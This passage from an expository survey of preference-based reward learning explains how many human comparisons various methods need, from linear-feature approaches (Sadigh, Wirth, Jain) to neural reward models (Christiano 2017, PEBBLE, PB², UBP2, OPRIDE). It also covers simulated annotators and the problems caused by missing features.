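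Fürnkranz and colleagues had used 60 comparisons for every sampled state in their version of the cancer task. The number is so much lower here partly because every answer constrains the same weights, and partly because the algorithm does not have to determine all of them. Akrour and colleagues expected that fewer answers than features would be enough to find one good policy, though too few to determine the weights. Although the annotator gives fewer answers, the algorithm still has to try out many policies between questions, without showing them to the annotator.

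### Narrowing down the weights

Accurate weights matter more when the agent has to cope with situations that it did not meet in training. A car that has learned one good manoeuvre still has to drive in other traffic. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, therefore chose questions that would rule out as many weights as possible, a criterion known as volume removal. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, her doctoral thesis, sets out the procedure:

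1. Start with a uniform probability distribution over all sets of weights up to a fixed size, and draw a sample from it.
2. Construct a traffic situation and two ways of driving through it. Choose them so that even the less informative of the two possible answers removes as much probability as possible from the sampled weights.
3. Ask the annotator which way of driving she prefers.
4. Lower the probability of all the weights that disagree with her, most of all for those that disagree strongly, and return to step 1.

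Step 4 only lowers probabilities, so one mistaken answer does not permanently rule out the correct weights. Both ways of driving start from the same position, and the other car moves the same way in both, so the annotator compares only the driving.

If the probabilities were lowered using the plain Bradley–Terry formula, a question about two identical trajectories would get the highest possible score. Every set of weights gives each answer a 50% chance, so either answer would appear to remove half of the probability, even though it gives no information about the weights. Sadigh's algorithm used a simpler formula that doesn't lower the probability of weights that agree with the answer, so identical trajectories score zero. According to Katz and colleagues, later work that maximised the expected information in the answer did better than volume removal.

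Five features described the car's driving: distance from the edge of the road, keeping to a lane, speed, heading, and distance from the other car. With a simulated driver whose answers followed hidden weights, the estimates came close to the true weights after 200 questions. They were more accurate than the estimates from two simpler methods given the same number of questions, one that did not choose its questions actively and one that picked them from a ready-made list. All the methods did better when Sadigh allowed questions about any differences in features, whether or not a real pair of trajectories could produce them, so the physics of driving rules out some useful questions.

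Each human participant answered only ten questions, and the algorithm started from a reference distribution instead of a uniform one. Participants preferred the resulting driving to driving with altered weights. But most of them ended up with very similar weights, so the study did not show that the method can capture individual taste. Sadigh attributed the similarity to the limited features and the simulator. The shared starting point may also explain it, since ten answers may not be enough to move far from that point.

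Informative questions can also be strange to answer. Katz and colleagues show an example that the information criterion produced for this simulator, which asks whether the user would rather the car crashed repeatedly into another car or left the road and drove backwards. They instead compared trajectories that were each optimal under some plausible set of weights, so that both options looked like deliberate driving. Active querying also favours pairs that different plausible weights rank differently. An annotator with no settled trade-off between speed and safety will often be unable to rank those pairs.

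### Fifteen features and two million preferences

Wirth and colleagues reported that the best methods typically needed 5 to 40 preferences to find an optimal policy in small control tasks, such as balancing a pole or swinging up a pendulum. Learning to evaluate chess positions with only 15 features took 2.12 million preferences for the best results. In theory, about 25,000 times fewer preferences, 85 in all, would determine the direction of the 15-weight vector to within one degree if every answer were perfect.

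The chess preferences came from databases of professional games. Commentators annotate these games with standard symbols, such as "!" for a good move, "??" for a blunder and "+−" for a decisive advantage for White. White should prefer a position marked as a decisive advantage to one marked as a slight advantage. Wirth and Fürnkranz converted the symbols into such preferences, fitted a linear utility function, and had the program choose the move leading to the position with the highest utility. Its play approached that of a program with a nearly optimal evaluation function written by hand.

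The demand for comparisons stayed high despite the small feature space, partly because nobody had chosen the pairs for what they would teach. Thousands of pairs in which one side is clearly winning mostly confirm what earlier pairs have shown. The commentators also made mistakes and applied the symbols differently from one another, whereas in the control tasks a program derived the preferences from numerical returns. *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, 2017), a thesis that includes the chess experiments, concluded that noise is the most substantial problem with human preferences.

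The features probably added to the noise. They came from the evaluation function of an existing chess program, which scores a position as it stands, whereas a commentator works out how play will continue. Two positions can have the same 15 feature values even though only one allows a winning combination. If commentators judge the two differently, no choice of weights can reproduce that difference, so it looks like an error.

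The figure of 2.12 million overstates the human effort, because each symbol can be used in many pairs. For example, 20 judgements that give ten positions one symbol and ten another yield 100 preferences. Even so, the chess experiments needed both a well-defined feature space and a great many preferences, whereas the 2017 verdict suggests that one of the two might be enough.

### Correcting a robot arm

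*Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (Jain, Wojcik and colleagues, 2013) went furthest in designing features by hand. Its robot, Baxter, moved groceries across a checkout. How the robot should move depends on the object and its surroundings. For example, it should keep a knife away from people and should not carry a heavy item over eggs.

Jain and colleagues described each movement by 75 numbers, of which 27 concerned the posture of the arm, 28 the tilt and shaking of the object, and 20 its distance from nearby surfaces and from the goal. Further features covered pairs of object properties, such as a heavy object above a fragile one. The researchers gave the robot complete information about the objects, so it did not have to recognise these properties itself.

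The user does not answer questions about two given trajectories. She sees the robot's proposals in order of estimated utility and clicks on the first one that is better than the top proposal, or she takes hold of the arm and moves part of the path. Either way, the robot learns that the new trajectory is better than its own. It then adds the difference in features to the weights:

new weights = old weights + features of the improved trajectory − features of the robot's trajectory

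If the user's improved movement tilts a cup by 5 degrees less than the robot's and stays 10 cm further from a laptop, the weight on tilt falls by 5 and the weight on distance rises by 10. The user's version only has to be better than the robot's, not the best possible.

To evaluate the rankings, an expert rated 1,300 trajectories from 1 to 5. The score below compares the rating of the trajectory that each method ranked first with the best rating available, and 1 is perfect. For the learned rankings, it is an average over 20 rounds of feedback:

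| Basis of the ranking | Score |
|---|---|
| Path planning that ignores preferences | 0.40 |
| Rules written by hand | 0.57 |
| Learned, distances from surfaces and goal only | 0.75 |
| Learned, pairs of objects only | 0.76 |
| Learned, posture of the arm only | 0.80 |
| Learned, tilt and movement of the object only | 0.86 |
| Learned, all features | 0.89 |

Every learned ranking beat the handwritten rules, even with a single group of features. It was evidently easier to list features that might matter than to specify by hand how much weight each should get.

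The weights also carried over to new tasks. A robot trained on other checkout tasks started with better rankings for new objects and surroundings than an untrained one. Transfer was harder when both the objects and the surroundings were new than when only one was. It depends on describing objects by their properties, so that what the robot learns from an egg carton applies to anything else marked as fragile.

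Five people trained the real robot on ten tasks each. On average, a task took three clicks, two corrections of the arm and five and a half minutes. The users rated the movements they had taught at about 3.8 out of 5. Two of the five gave higher ratings to the movements that other people had taught, so the robot seems to have learned mostly what people have in common. Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, extended the method to a second robot, PR2, and offered three ways to make corrections.

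The five corrections per task are not directly comparable with five yes-or-no answers. Moving the arm shows the robot a better path that it might not have found itself, while a comparison only identifies the better of two existing paths.

### What the designer has to supply

With fixed features, old answers remain useful, unlike in the races between policies. Each answer narrows down the same weights, which the algorithm can use to score any trajectory whose features it can compute.

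In return, the designer has to get the features right. According to Katz and colleagues, the features have to represent what a user cares about, distinguish one user's tastes from another's, and have a suitable mathematical form. The form matters for the delivery robot because a linear weight on distance makes the step from 10 cm to 50 cm worth exactly as much as the step from 310 cm to 350 cm. Few people would value the two steps equally, so the designer might stop counting distance beyond a metre, but then she has to choose that cutoff herself.

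The same problem occurs in the driving simulation. Katz and colleagues' feature for avoiding collisions is

−exp(−(7 × sideways distance² + 3 × distance along the road²)).

This feature equals −1 when the two cars are in the same place and approaches 0 as they move apart. The lanes are 0.17 units apart, so two cars driving side by side in neighbouring lanes get −0.82, which is 82% of the penalty for a complete overlap. A driver may consider driving side by side normal and an overlap a disaster. Her answers can change the weight on this feature, but this scales both penalties by the same factor. Only the designer can change the 7 and the 3, and if the designer has left out something the driver cares about, asking more questions will not add it.

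Wirth and colleagues doubted that designers can always find a suitable feature space with few dimensions, and noted that many tasks need a large number of features for the policy to be good enough.

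## 2017 to 2026: neural reward models and the number of answers they need

Christiano and colleagues used a neural network as the reward model instead of a fixed list of features. The network is a function with thousands of adjustable weights that scores each step based on whatever the agent observes. In Atari video games, the observation was the last four screen images, each 84 by 84 pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers. Nothing in the input marked which numbers showed a ball, an enemy or a wall. The network had to learn this from the comparisons, so it needed more of them than a model with fixed features would. Researchers have since tried to reduce the number of comparisons, but mostly in experiments where programs rather than people gave the answers.

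### The method of 2017

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to raise the total score from the current reward model.
2. A program cuts short clips from the agent's behaviour and sends pairs of them to the annotator.
3. The program refits the reward model to the answers, using the Bradley–Terry loss, and the agent switches to the new version.

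None of the three waits for the others, so the agent keeps practising while the annotator thinks. The drawback is that the agent's reward keeps changing. Christiano and colleagues chose algorithms that cope well with this because they learn only from the agent's latest behaviour, and so make little use of scores from an outdated reward model.

The reward model is really an ensemble of three networks. Each one trains on a different random sample of the answers, and the agent's reward is the average of their scores. The ensemble also helps to choose the questions. The program draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs, and each network predicts how likely the annotator is to prefer the first clip:

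| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Pair B | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Pair C | 95% | 93% | 96% |

The program would ask about pair A, where the predictions vary most, because any answer will count against at least one of the networks. The networks agree on the other two pairs, so there is less to learn from an answer. Christiano and colleagues called this way of choosing pairs a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

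For the simulated robots, a quarter of the comparisons showed an untrained agent. After that, comparisons gradually became less frequent, falling to half the initial rate after two million steps. Asking for all the comparisons at the start worked badly. In Pong, a game like table tennis, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score, so the rallies went on endlessly. Because all the clips came from unskilled play, the reward model learned only part of the goal.

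An answer about a clip was much more useful than an answer about a single image, but people needed a while to understand even a very short clip. For longer clips, the time they took grew roughly in proportion to the length. Christiano and colleagues used the shortest clips for which this was true.

### What people's answers achieved

| Task | Human answers |
|---|---|
| Simulated robots, such as walkers and swimmers | 700 per task |
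| Atari games | 5,500 per game |
| A one-legged robot doing backflips | 900 |
| A two-legged robot running on one leg | 800 |
| Keeping level with other cars in a racing game | about 1,300 |

Contractors answered the questions for most of the robots and for the games. They took 3 to 5 seconds per answer, which added up to between 30 minutes and 5 hours per task. Nobody had a reward function for the last three behaviours, and the researchers judged these clips themselves. They spent less than an hour judging the backflips, and the robot learned to flip repeatedly and land upright.

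Christiano and colleagues also trained agents with a simulated annotator, a program that always picked the clip with more of the task's hidden reward. With 700 simulated answers, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained directly on that reward. A human answer was worth between half a simulated answer and a whole one, depending on the robot.

The gap was clearer in the games. Training on 5,500 human answers usually worked about as well as training on 5,500 simulated ones or slightly worse, and often only about as well as training on roughly 3,300, which is 40% fewer. Christiano and colleagues suggested possible causes: people made mistakes, different contractors judged the same game differently, and they worked at an uneven pace, so that too many answers covered the same stage of learning. In Qbert, a game about hopping around a pyramid of blocks, the agent trained by people never got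 past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

People did better than the program on two tasks. In the task with a four-legged robot, they had instructions to favour clips in which it stood upright, which turned out to be a useful intermediate goal. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that acts at random rarely overtakes anyone, so it learns little from the game's own score, but people also gave it credit for getting closer to the cars ahead. But all the results with human answers come from single runs, so small differences mean little.

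The contractors also had written rules to follow. For the one-legged robot, the better clip was the one with more movement to the right, and height mattered only if the two were roughly tied. The researchers had already decided what was important, and the contractors only had to recognise it on video. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people can apply a rule quickly and fairly accurately. The evidence is weaker for goals that are hard to write as a rule, because it comes from three behaviours judged by the people who designed the method.

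### Why giving up features takes more answers

Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues had in 2012, but used less than ten times as much human time, because the annotators watched short clips instead of whole trajectories. The number of answers is therefore only a rough measure of the work.

The number of answers rises a hundredfold because a neural reward model also has to learn which features matter. With fixed features, every answer narrows down the same few weights. A network that works from the delivery robot's camera images has many more possible explanations for each answer. If the preferred crossing kept further away from people but also passed a red chair, the network could learn to reward the distance, the chair or anything else that differed between the clips. Ruling out the wrong explanations takes more comparisons,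 in which these things vary separately.

A flexible network's scores are also reliable only for behaviour similar to that in the clips. As the agent improves, it gets into situations that no earlier clip covered, so the annotator has to answer new questions about them. Without such questions, the agent in Pong ended up playing endless rallies.

The number of answers does not grow in proportion to the number of weights, though. With linear features and perfect answers, each extra weight required about six more answers. The robots' reward networks had two layers of 64 units, with 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights between those layers alone. At six answers each, those weights would require about 25,000 answers, but 700 were enough. Many settings of the weights produce the same ranking, and the fitting procedure penalised large weights, which favours simple functions.

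The hidden rewards for the robots were also simple, at most quadratic functions of the network's inputs, which included positions and speeds. Christiano and colleagues noted that a simpler reward model would have been enough for these tasks. The games, in which the network started from pixels, took eight times as many answers, but they are also harder in other ways.

### PEBBLE: exploring first and reusing experience

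Christiano and colleagues saw little to gain from reducing the number of answers further. They estimated that 5,000 answers took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one game cost about $25. The costs look much less favorable for robot arms, because many of their tasks have several stages, and nobody can compare two ways of moving a block until the robot has learned to pick it up.

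Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, tackled two sources of waste. The first is that a new agent moves at random, and two clips of a robot twitching on the spot give the annotator nothing to judge. PEBBLE therefore lets the agent explore before anyone answers a question. In this phase the agent gets a reward for unfamiliar states:

exploration reward = log(distance to the k-th nearest state visited so far)

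A distance of 0.1 gives a reward of −2.3 and a distance of 1 gives 0, so the agent gets more reward for going where it has rarely been. By the time the questions start, it can move in varied ways that are worth comparing.

The other source of waste is discarded experience. PEBBLE stores everything the agent has done and learns from it repeatedly. Whenever the reward model changes, the algorithm recalculates the reward for every stored step, so the agent never learns from outdated rewards. This mainly reduces how much the agent has to practice in the environment. It reduces the number of answers needed only indirectly, by letting the agent learn more from each version of the reward model.

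The number of answers PEBBLE needs depends heavily on the task. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark by largely the same team, gave it 500 to 2,000 simulated answers for two walking tasks, but 10,000 or 20,000 for two robot-arm tasks. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) report that it needed 25,000 answers to learn to open a drawer, and up to 50,000 for some other tasks in Meta-World, a standard collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. At the 2017 contractors' pace of 1,000 answers an hour, a person would need 25 to 50 hours to teach a robot one of these skills.

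### Pretraining on related tasks

Opening a drawer has much in common with opening a window, so a reward model should not have to learn each from scratch. Hejna and Sadigh trained their reward model on ten earlier tasks before asking any questions about a new one. They used meta-learning to find starting weights that need only a small adjustment to fit any of the earlier tasks, in the hope that a small adjustment would also be enough for a new task.

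Each time new answers arrive, the algorithm resets the model to these starting weights and refits it to all the answers about the new task. A version that continued from its latest weights did worse.

Hejna and Sadigh tested the method on six new Meta-World tasks with 1,250 answers, one twentieth of the largest number (25,000) that Lee and colleagues had used for PEBBLE. It succeeded nearly 100% of the time on almost all of the tasks, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful from so few answers. Giving 1,250 answers takes a little over an hour, which made it practical to train policies with human annotators. Hejna and Sadigh also used the method on a physical robot arm.

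Part of the saving comes from reward functions that someone had already written for the ten earlier tasks. These functions supplied the comparisons for pretraining, although preference-based reinforcement learning is supposed to make them unnecessary. Hejna and Sadigh point out that the comparisons could also come from people or existing policies, but that would take work too. Pretraining makes sense for a robot that will learn many similar tasks, but it doesn't help with the first one.

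Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*, also trained an agent on earlier tasks, then used comparisons to adapt its policy to a new task. Their algorithm picks the questions with the most informative answers and allows for wrong answers.

### Three agents instead of one

An agent that maximises the current reward model tends to behave much the same way every time, so the annotator keeps seeing similar clips. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) argue in *PB²* that the usual ensemble of reward networks does not solve this problem, because the networks soon become very similar. When they trained several agents, each with its own network from an ensemble, the results were about the same as with one agent and one network. This casts doubt on disagreement between networks as a measure of what the algorithm has yet to learn.

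PB² trains three agents on one shared reward model and makes them behave differently. One agent, the anchor, only maximises the learned reward. The other two also get a bonus that depends on a classifier, which looks at a state and guesses which agent is in it:

bonus = λ × log(probability the classifier gives to the right agent)

If the classifier cannot tell the three agents apart, it assigns the right one a probability of 1/3, and the logarithm is −1.10. If it assigns the right agent a probability of 90%, the logarithm is −0.11. An agent can therefore increase its bonus by going where the others do not. With the delivery robot, one agent might keep to the left wall while another drives down the middle, which gives the annotator a clear choice.

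An agent gets the bonus only while its learned return is at least 90% of the anchor's, so it can't earn the bonus for behaviour that is merely unusual. The bonus also stops for a while after each update of the reward model so the agents can adjust to the new scores.

Driss and colleagues used very few simulated answers, at most 10 or 20 for finding a way to a goal and 100 to 1,000 for walking and running. In an open arena, PB² had an average return of −211 after 4 answers, against −406 for QPA, a leading single-agent method. After 10 answers QPA was slightly ahead, at −112 against −127. In a maze, PB² trailed after 8 answers but led by 146 to 111 after 20. Each figure is an average of only five runs that varied a lot, so the evidence that PB² does better with so few answers is weak.

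They left out the Meta-World tasks because these often take 2,000 to 3,000 answers, which they considered unrealistic for human annotators.

### Planning under uncertainty

Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested their agent on Meta-World in *UBP2*. The agent learns to predict the effects of its actions, so it can evaluate plans before acting. At each step, it compares 512 possible sequences of 7 or 11 actions and refines the best of them over several rounds. It then carries out only the first action of the resulting plan and plans again.

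The agent scores a plan by adding its predicted reward, the estimated value of the state it ends in, and bonuses for uncertainty. It measures uncertainty by how much the networks disagree within each of its ensembles, which predict reward, the effects of actions and long-term value. It therefore seeks out situations that are promising or poorly understood. Once the answers run out, it stops planning and follows an ordinary learned policy.

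UBP2 also chooses its questions differently from the 2017 method. It scores each pair by adding the standard deviation of the predictions to the average predicted chance that the first clip wins, then asks about the pair with the highest score. In the earlier table, pair A would score 0.83, pair B 0.50 and pair C 0.96, so UBP2 would choose pair C, where all the networks already predict the same answer. On the harder tasks, this rule worked better than choosing by disagreement or by how close the prediction was to 50%, even though such a predictable answer would usually be expected to add very little information. Nabail and colleagues explain that their rule favours clips with a high predicted reward, so the answers improve the reward model where it matters for planning. Pairs like C should also be easier for a person to judge, though the experiments used only simulated answers.

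The table shows success rates averaged over the whole of training, for UBP2 and for a version without the uncertainty bonuses or the new way of choosing questions:

| Task | Answers allowed | UBP2 | Simplified version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a door | 500 | 98% | 96% |
| Opening a door | 2,000 | 71% | 62% |
| Opening a drawer | 5,000 | 78% | 44% |
| Hammering | 10,000 | 30% | 15% |

UBP2 averaged 76% over ten tasks, compared with 63% for the simplified version and about 61% for two methods that do not plan. Removing only the bonus for uncertainty about the reward barely changed the average (75.5%), but going back to choosing questions in the ordinary way lowered it to 69%.

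These results mostly show faster learning from the same number of answers. Nabail and colleagues took their numbers of answers from earlier work and tested smaller numbers on only two tasks, where UBP2 still did well. The hammering task remained difficult even with 10,000 answers.

The agents in the main experiments also received measurements of the robot and its surroundings rather than images. Driss and colleagues used measurements too, 17 for their running robot and 78 for their four-legged robot. When Nabail and colleagues switched to images, methods that do not plan did better than UBP2 on one of the two tasks. With a neural reward model, the designer does not have to choose the mathematical form of the features, but most of the lower answer counts still depend on someone having measured the relevant quantities.

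### Ten questions about stored behaviour

The lowest count, ten answers, comes from a different setting, in which the agent cannot practise. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a large collection of recorded trajectories without rewards. The algorithm chooses ten pairs of segments, learns a reward from the answers, uses it to score the whole collection and derives a policy from the scored data.

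With so few questions, the choice of pairs matters a great deal. OPRIDE trains several reward models, and for each one a value function, V, which estimates long-term return. It then looks for the trajectories A and B with the largest

|(V1(A) − V2(A)) − (V1(B) − V2(B))|.

Suppose the first value function gives A 8 and B 3, while the second gives A 4 and B 9. The first minus the second is 4 on A and −6 on B, so the result is |4 − (−6)| = 10, and the answer will count against one of the two functions. If the second gave A 18 and B 13 instead, the difference would be −10 on both trajectories, and the result would be |−10 − (−10)| = 0. Both functions would favour A by 5 points, so the answer could not help to choose between them.

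Because the formula uses long-term value, it favours questions about differences that affect which policy is best. Choosing questions by disagreement about rewards can waste them on behaviour that no good policy would include. OPRIDE also gives less weight to the distant future wherever its value estimates vary most, which makes it less likely to favour behaviour whose reward has been overestimated.

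On ten Meta-World tasks, OPRIDE averaged a score of 65 after ten answers. The next best method scored 57, and a method that chose questions by disagreement scored 30. OPRIDE's lead was smaller in a set of mazes, where it scored 57 against 53.

Ten answers can be enough here because the recordings already contain useful behaviour, and the algorithm only has to identify it. In some tasks the answers barely matter. Yang and colleagues ran the same learning algorithm with a reward of zero for every step, and on an object-pushing task it scored 57.5, against 59.1 with OPRIDE's ten answers. Algorithms of this kind stay close to the recorded behaviour, which can be good enough by itself. But on a sweeping task, the ten answers raised the score from 29 to 79. The figure of ten doesn't include the work of collecting the recordings, and it would be misleading to compare it with the 25,000 answers for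 an agent that had to discover how a drawer opens.

### Simulated annotators that make mistakes

Until 2021, the usual simulated annotator was perfect: it always preferred the clip with the higher hidden return. It answers instantly and costs nothing, so researchers can repeat an experiment many times and measure exactly how well the agent did. B-Pref keeps these advantages but adds five imperfect annotators, each with a single flaw:

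| Annotator | How it answers | How well the leading methods did |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Always prefers the higher return | Fairly well |
| Noisy | Follows the Bradley–Terry probabilities | Often badly |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time | Often badly |
| Skipping | Declines when both clips are poor | Fairly well |
| Tying | Calls clips equal when their returns are close | Fairly well |
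| Short-sighted | Gives later steps more weight | No separate conclusion |

The methods were PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method. PEBBLE did better in most cases, especially with the robot arm.

The skipping and tying annotators use a threshold that rises as the agent improves. If the agent earns 600 in an episode of 1,000 steps, an average clip of 50 steps earns 30, and the threshold is a tenth of that, or 3. The tying annotator then calls two clips equal if their returns differ by less than 3, and the skipping annotator declines to compare them if both returns are below 3. B-Pref calls the skipped pairs incomparable, but they are not incomparable in the sense of a partial order, because the program could rank them.

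The short-sighted annotator represents a person who mainly remembers the end of a clip. Each step counts for 10% less than the one after it. In a clip of 50 steps, the last ten make up 65% of the total weight, and the first step has less than 1% of the last step's weight.

Lee and colleagues found that, on a difficult task with a four-legged robot, an annotator who skips some comparisons or declares ties can be more useful than a perfect one. A likely reason is that a perfect annotator picks a winner even if the returns are 30.1 and 30.0, and the answer looks the same as if they were 30 and 10. The Bradley–Terry loss then pushes the two scores apart even though they should be almost equal. A tie would pull them together.

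Wrong answers do more harm than missing ones. The error-prone annotator makes mistakes as often on obvious pairs as on close ones, and mistakes on obvious pairs distort the fitted reward model most. Lee and colleagues tried to reduce the harm by treating every answer as only 95% certain, but this hardly helped.

They also compared ways of choosing questions on the four-legged robot. Asking about clips where the predictions were uncertain worked better than asking at random, even though it led to more ties. Choosing clips to cover as many different situations as possible brought no improvement.

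### Why simulated counts do not carry over to people

As with fixed features, the most informative questions often compare two options of nearly equal value. In simulation, an error-free program answers these questions correctly, so the methods that need the fewest answers there may rely on the questions that people answer least accurately.

Driss and colleagues tested something close to this. Their simulated annotator answered at random whenever two returns were within a certain percentage of each other. They describe it as B-Pref's tying annotator, but it is much harsher because it never labels two clips as equal. With perfect answers, PB² and QPA did about equally well on the walking and running tasks. When the annotator answered at random for returns within 10% of each other, PB² reached a return of about 750 on one walking task, compared with 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE, all with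 100 answers.

Simulated annotators also differ from people in ways that B-Pref does not cover. Even the flawed ones judge a clip by adding up rewards for its steps, as the reward model does. A person may instead object to one frightening moment in an otherwise good clip, or to something the agent's sensors do not measure.

A program can also judge clips that would confuse a person. UBP2 compares segments of only ten steps, while the 2017 robot clips had 15 to 60 steps and lasted 1.5 seconds. Christiano and colleagues found that people needed time just to understand what was happening in very short clips, so giving fewer answers about clips as short as UBP2's would not necessarily mean less work.

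The four-legged robot and the racing agent, however, learned more from people's answers than from the hidden reward, because people recognised progress that the reward did not measure well. The number of simulated answers a method needs can therefore be higher or lower than the number of human answers it would need, and there is no fixed rate for converting one into the other. The 40% figure from the Atari games applies to one method, one group of contractors and one set of instructions.

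The published counts also leave out the answers used for tuning. Lee and colleagues tuned both methods separately for each task in B-Pref, and Nabail and colleagues did the same with the length of UBP2's plans. Each trial run can use a full set of answers. A program can supply these without human effort, but with people, trying five settings of a method that needs 1,000 answers could take 5,000, unless settings found in simulation also work for human annotators.

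## 2018 to 2026: where the features come from and what happens when they are wrong

A missing feature can make a consistent annotator look careless, as it may have done with the chess commentators. Suppose the delivery robot's algorithm describes each crossing by its time and its number of sharp turns, but not by its distance from people. The annotator cares about all three. For her, each second costs 1 point, each sharp turn costs 1 point, and each centimetre of distance is worth 0.2 points. Two of her answers are:

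| Comparison | First crossing | Second crossing | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 seconds, 1 turn, 50 cm | 25 seconds, 1 turn, 20 cm | First |
| 2 | 20 seconds, 1 turn, 20 cm | 25 seconds, 1 turn, 50 cm | Second |

Both choices follow from her utilities. The first crossing is better by 11 points in comparison 1, and the second is better by 1 point in comparison 2. But the algorithm receives the same two descriptions both times, with opposite answers. Its best fit gives time a weight of zero and predicts 50% for each comparison. The annotator then seems to answer at random and not care about speed.

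The error is harder to notice when the missing feature is correlated with one that the algorithm has. Suppose the robot avoids people by swerving, and each extra sharp turn adds 20 cm of distance. The annotator values the 20 cm at 4 points and subtracts 1 point for the turn, so each turn improves a crossing by 3 points. Without a feature for distance, the algorithm gives sharp turns a weight of +3, which fits every answer. In an empty room, the robot may then make ten pointless turns because they raise the learned utility by 30 points, even though the annotator would subtract 10 points for them.

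### Noticing and teaching a missing feature

Tracking uncertainty about the weights does not solve this. The probabilities of the possible weights add up to 1, so some weights will look likely even if none are right. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu et al., 2020) raised this problem for robots that learn from demonstrations and from people pushing them. Its robot arm also estimates how well any of the objectives it can represent explains what the person did, and learns more from that input when the explanation is better.

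The same check would work on the two opposite answers in the table, because no weights explain both. It would not detect the swerving robot's false weights, because they fit perfectly. A poor fit can come from either a missing feature or a careless annotator, and repeating a question can help tell which. Someone who answers at random will often give a different answer when comparison 1 is repeated, which this annotator will almost never do.

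Once the robot detects that a feature is missing, a person can teach it that feature. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) introduced feature traces, in which a person puts the robot in a state where the missing feature is strong and then guides it through states where the feature gets steadily weaker. For the delivery robot, she might start right next to somebody and steer away. The feature should be close to 1 at the start and close to 0 at the end, and each state should have a lower value than the one before. A trace of 20 states therefore orders 190 pairs of states, far more than a single comparison does.

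The traces have to be varied. If the person only steers the robot away to the left, the robot may learn "further left" instead of "further away". Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could propose starting states where several versions of the learned feature give different values. They also assume that the person knows which feature is missing, which is reasonable in their setting because she has just corrected the robot. Someone who has only picked the better of two videos may not know which feature decided the choice.

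*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to a robot that starts without the features it needs. The person teaches each missing feature separately, then demonstrates the whole task. This can reduce the data needed to learn the reward and help the learned reward generalise, but the person, rather than the designer, now has to think of every feature that matters.

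### Learning an extra feature from the same answers

Katz and colleagues asked the annotator only for comparisons. In their driving simulation, they added a fifth feature to the four hand-coded ones and computed it with a small neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units. The network's inputs were the car's sideways position, heading and speed, and its distance from the other car. They used the same answers to train the network and to learn the weights of all five features.

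Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 actively chosen questions and then 75 test questions that were the same for everyone. The extra feature improved predictions of the test answers for 14 of the 15 drivers, by between 2% and 21%. On 75 questions, a gain of 2% is only one or two answers, but 14 improvements out of 15 are very unlikely to be luck. The exception was the driver whose answers the hand-coded features already predicted best.

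The experiment also helps explain why Sadigh's participants, who answered only ten questions from a shared starting point, ended up with such similar weights. Katz and colleagues asked ten times as many questions and started from a uniform distribution, yet with the hand-coded features alone, the best trajectories were still almost identical for all but one driver. The trajectories varied more when the learned feature was added, which suggests that the hand-coded features had not captured some differences in taste.

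For one driver, the learned feature was highest just to the left of the other car, where the hand-coded collision feature imposes a heavy penalty.

The network still depended on its inputs. Because it received only the straight-line distance between the cars, it could not distinguish being in front from being behind. When Katz and colleagues added an input that indicated which car was in front, the same driver turned out to prefer being in front.

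### Asking which features matter

Annotators can often explain their choices, but an ordinary comparison does not record the explanation. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) also asked people which option was better on each feature, and had them describe in words which features had decided their choice. The researchers assumed that features a person did not mention were irrelevant to that choice.

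This assumption lets the algorithm generate extra training data. Suppose the annotator prefers a crossing with one sharp turn and 50 cm of distance to one with three turns and 20 cm, and mentions only distance. The algorithm can then swap the turn counts and record that she would also prefer three turns and 50 cm to one turn and 20 cm. This swap would have prevented the false weight of +3, because it breaks the link between turns and distance.

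Peng and colleagues tested the idea on choices between mushrooms with six features, such as colour and smell. If the two mushrooms differ on every feature and k features go unmentioned, the algorithm can swap any combination of the k, which gives 2^k − 1 new comparisons:

| Features that matter | Features not mentioned | New comparisons from one answer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 1 | 5 | 31 |

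This is why the method outperformed ordinary comparisons by the most when only one feature mattered. It still did better when all six features mattered, because the separate judgements of each feature help even without swaps. In a second task, choosing flights, Peng and colleagues used descriptions that people had written for an earlier study. GPT-4 matched each description to a list of eight features, and the method again learned faster than one using comparisons alone.

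They also recruited 36 people, 12 for each type of question, who each answered 30 questions about mushrooms. Their answers gave much the same result as the simulated ones. People who also judged each feature found the task harder than those who only compared mushrooms. Oddly, people who did both and also wrote a description did not report more difficulty, though with groups this small, this could be chance.

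Unlike ordinary annotators, the participants also knew exactly which features counted, because they received the reward function and learned to calculate each mushroom's score from it. Someone judging a robot may leave out a feature because it seems obvious or because the two options are equal on it. Peng and colleagues partly allowed for this by swapping only the values that appeared in the pair, rather than treating the feature as irrelevant everywhere.

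Swapping also requires features that can vary independently. Peng and colleagues point out that it is not clear how to swap the toxicity of two pieces of text and leave the rest unchanged. And if distance is not on the algorithm's list of features, an annotator who mentions it tells the designer what is missing, but the algorithm cannot use her comment.

### Too many features

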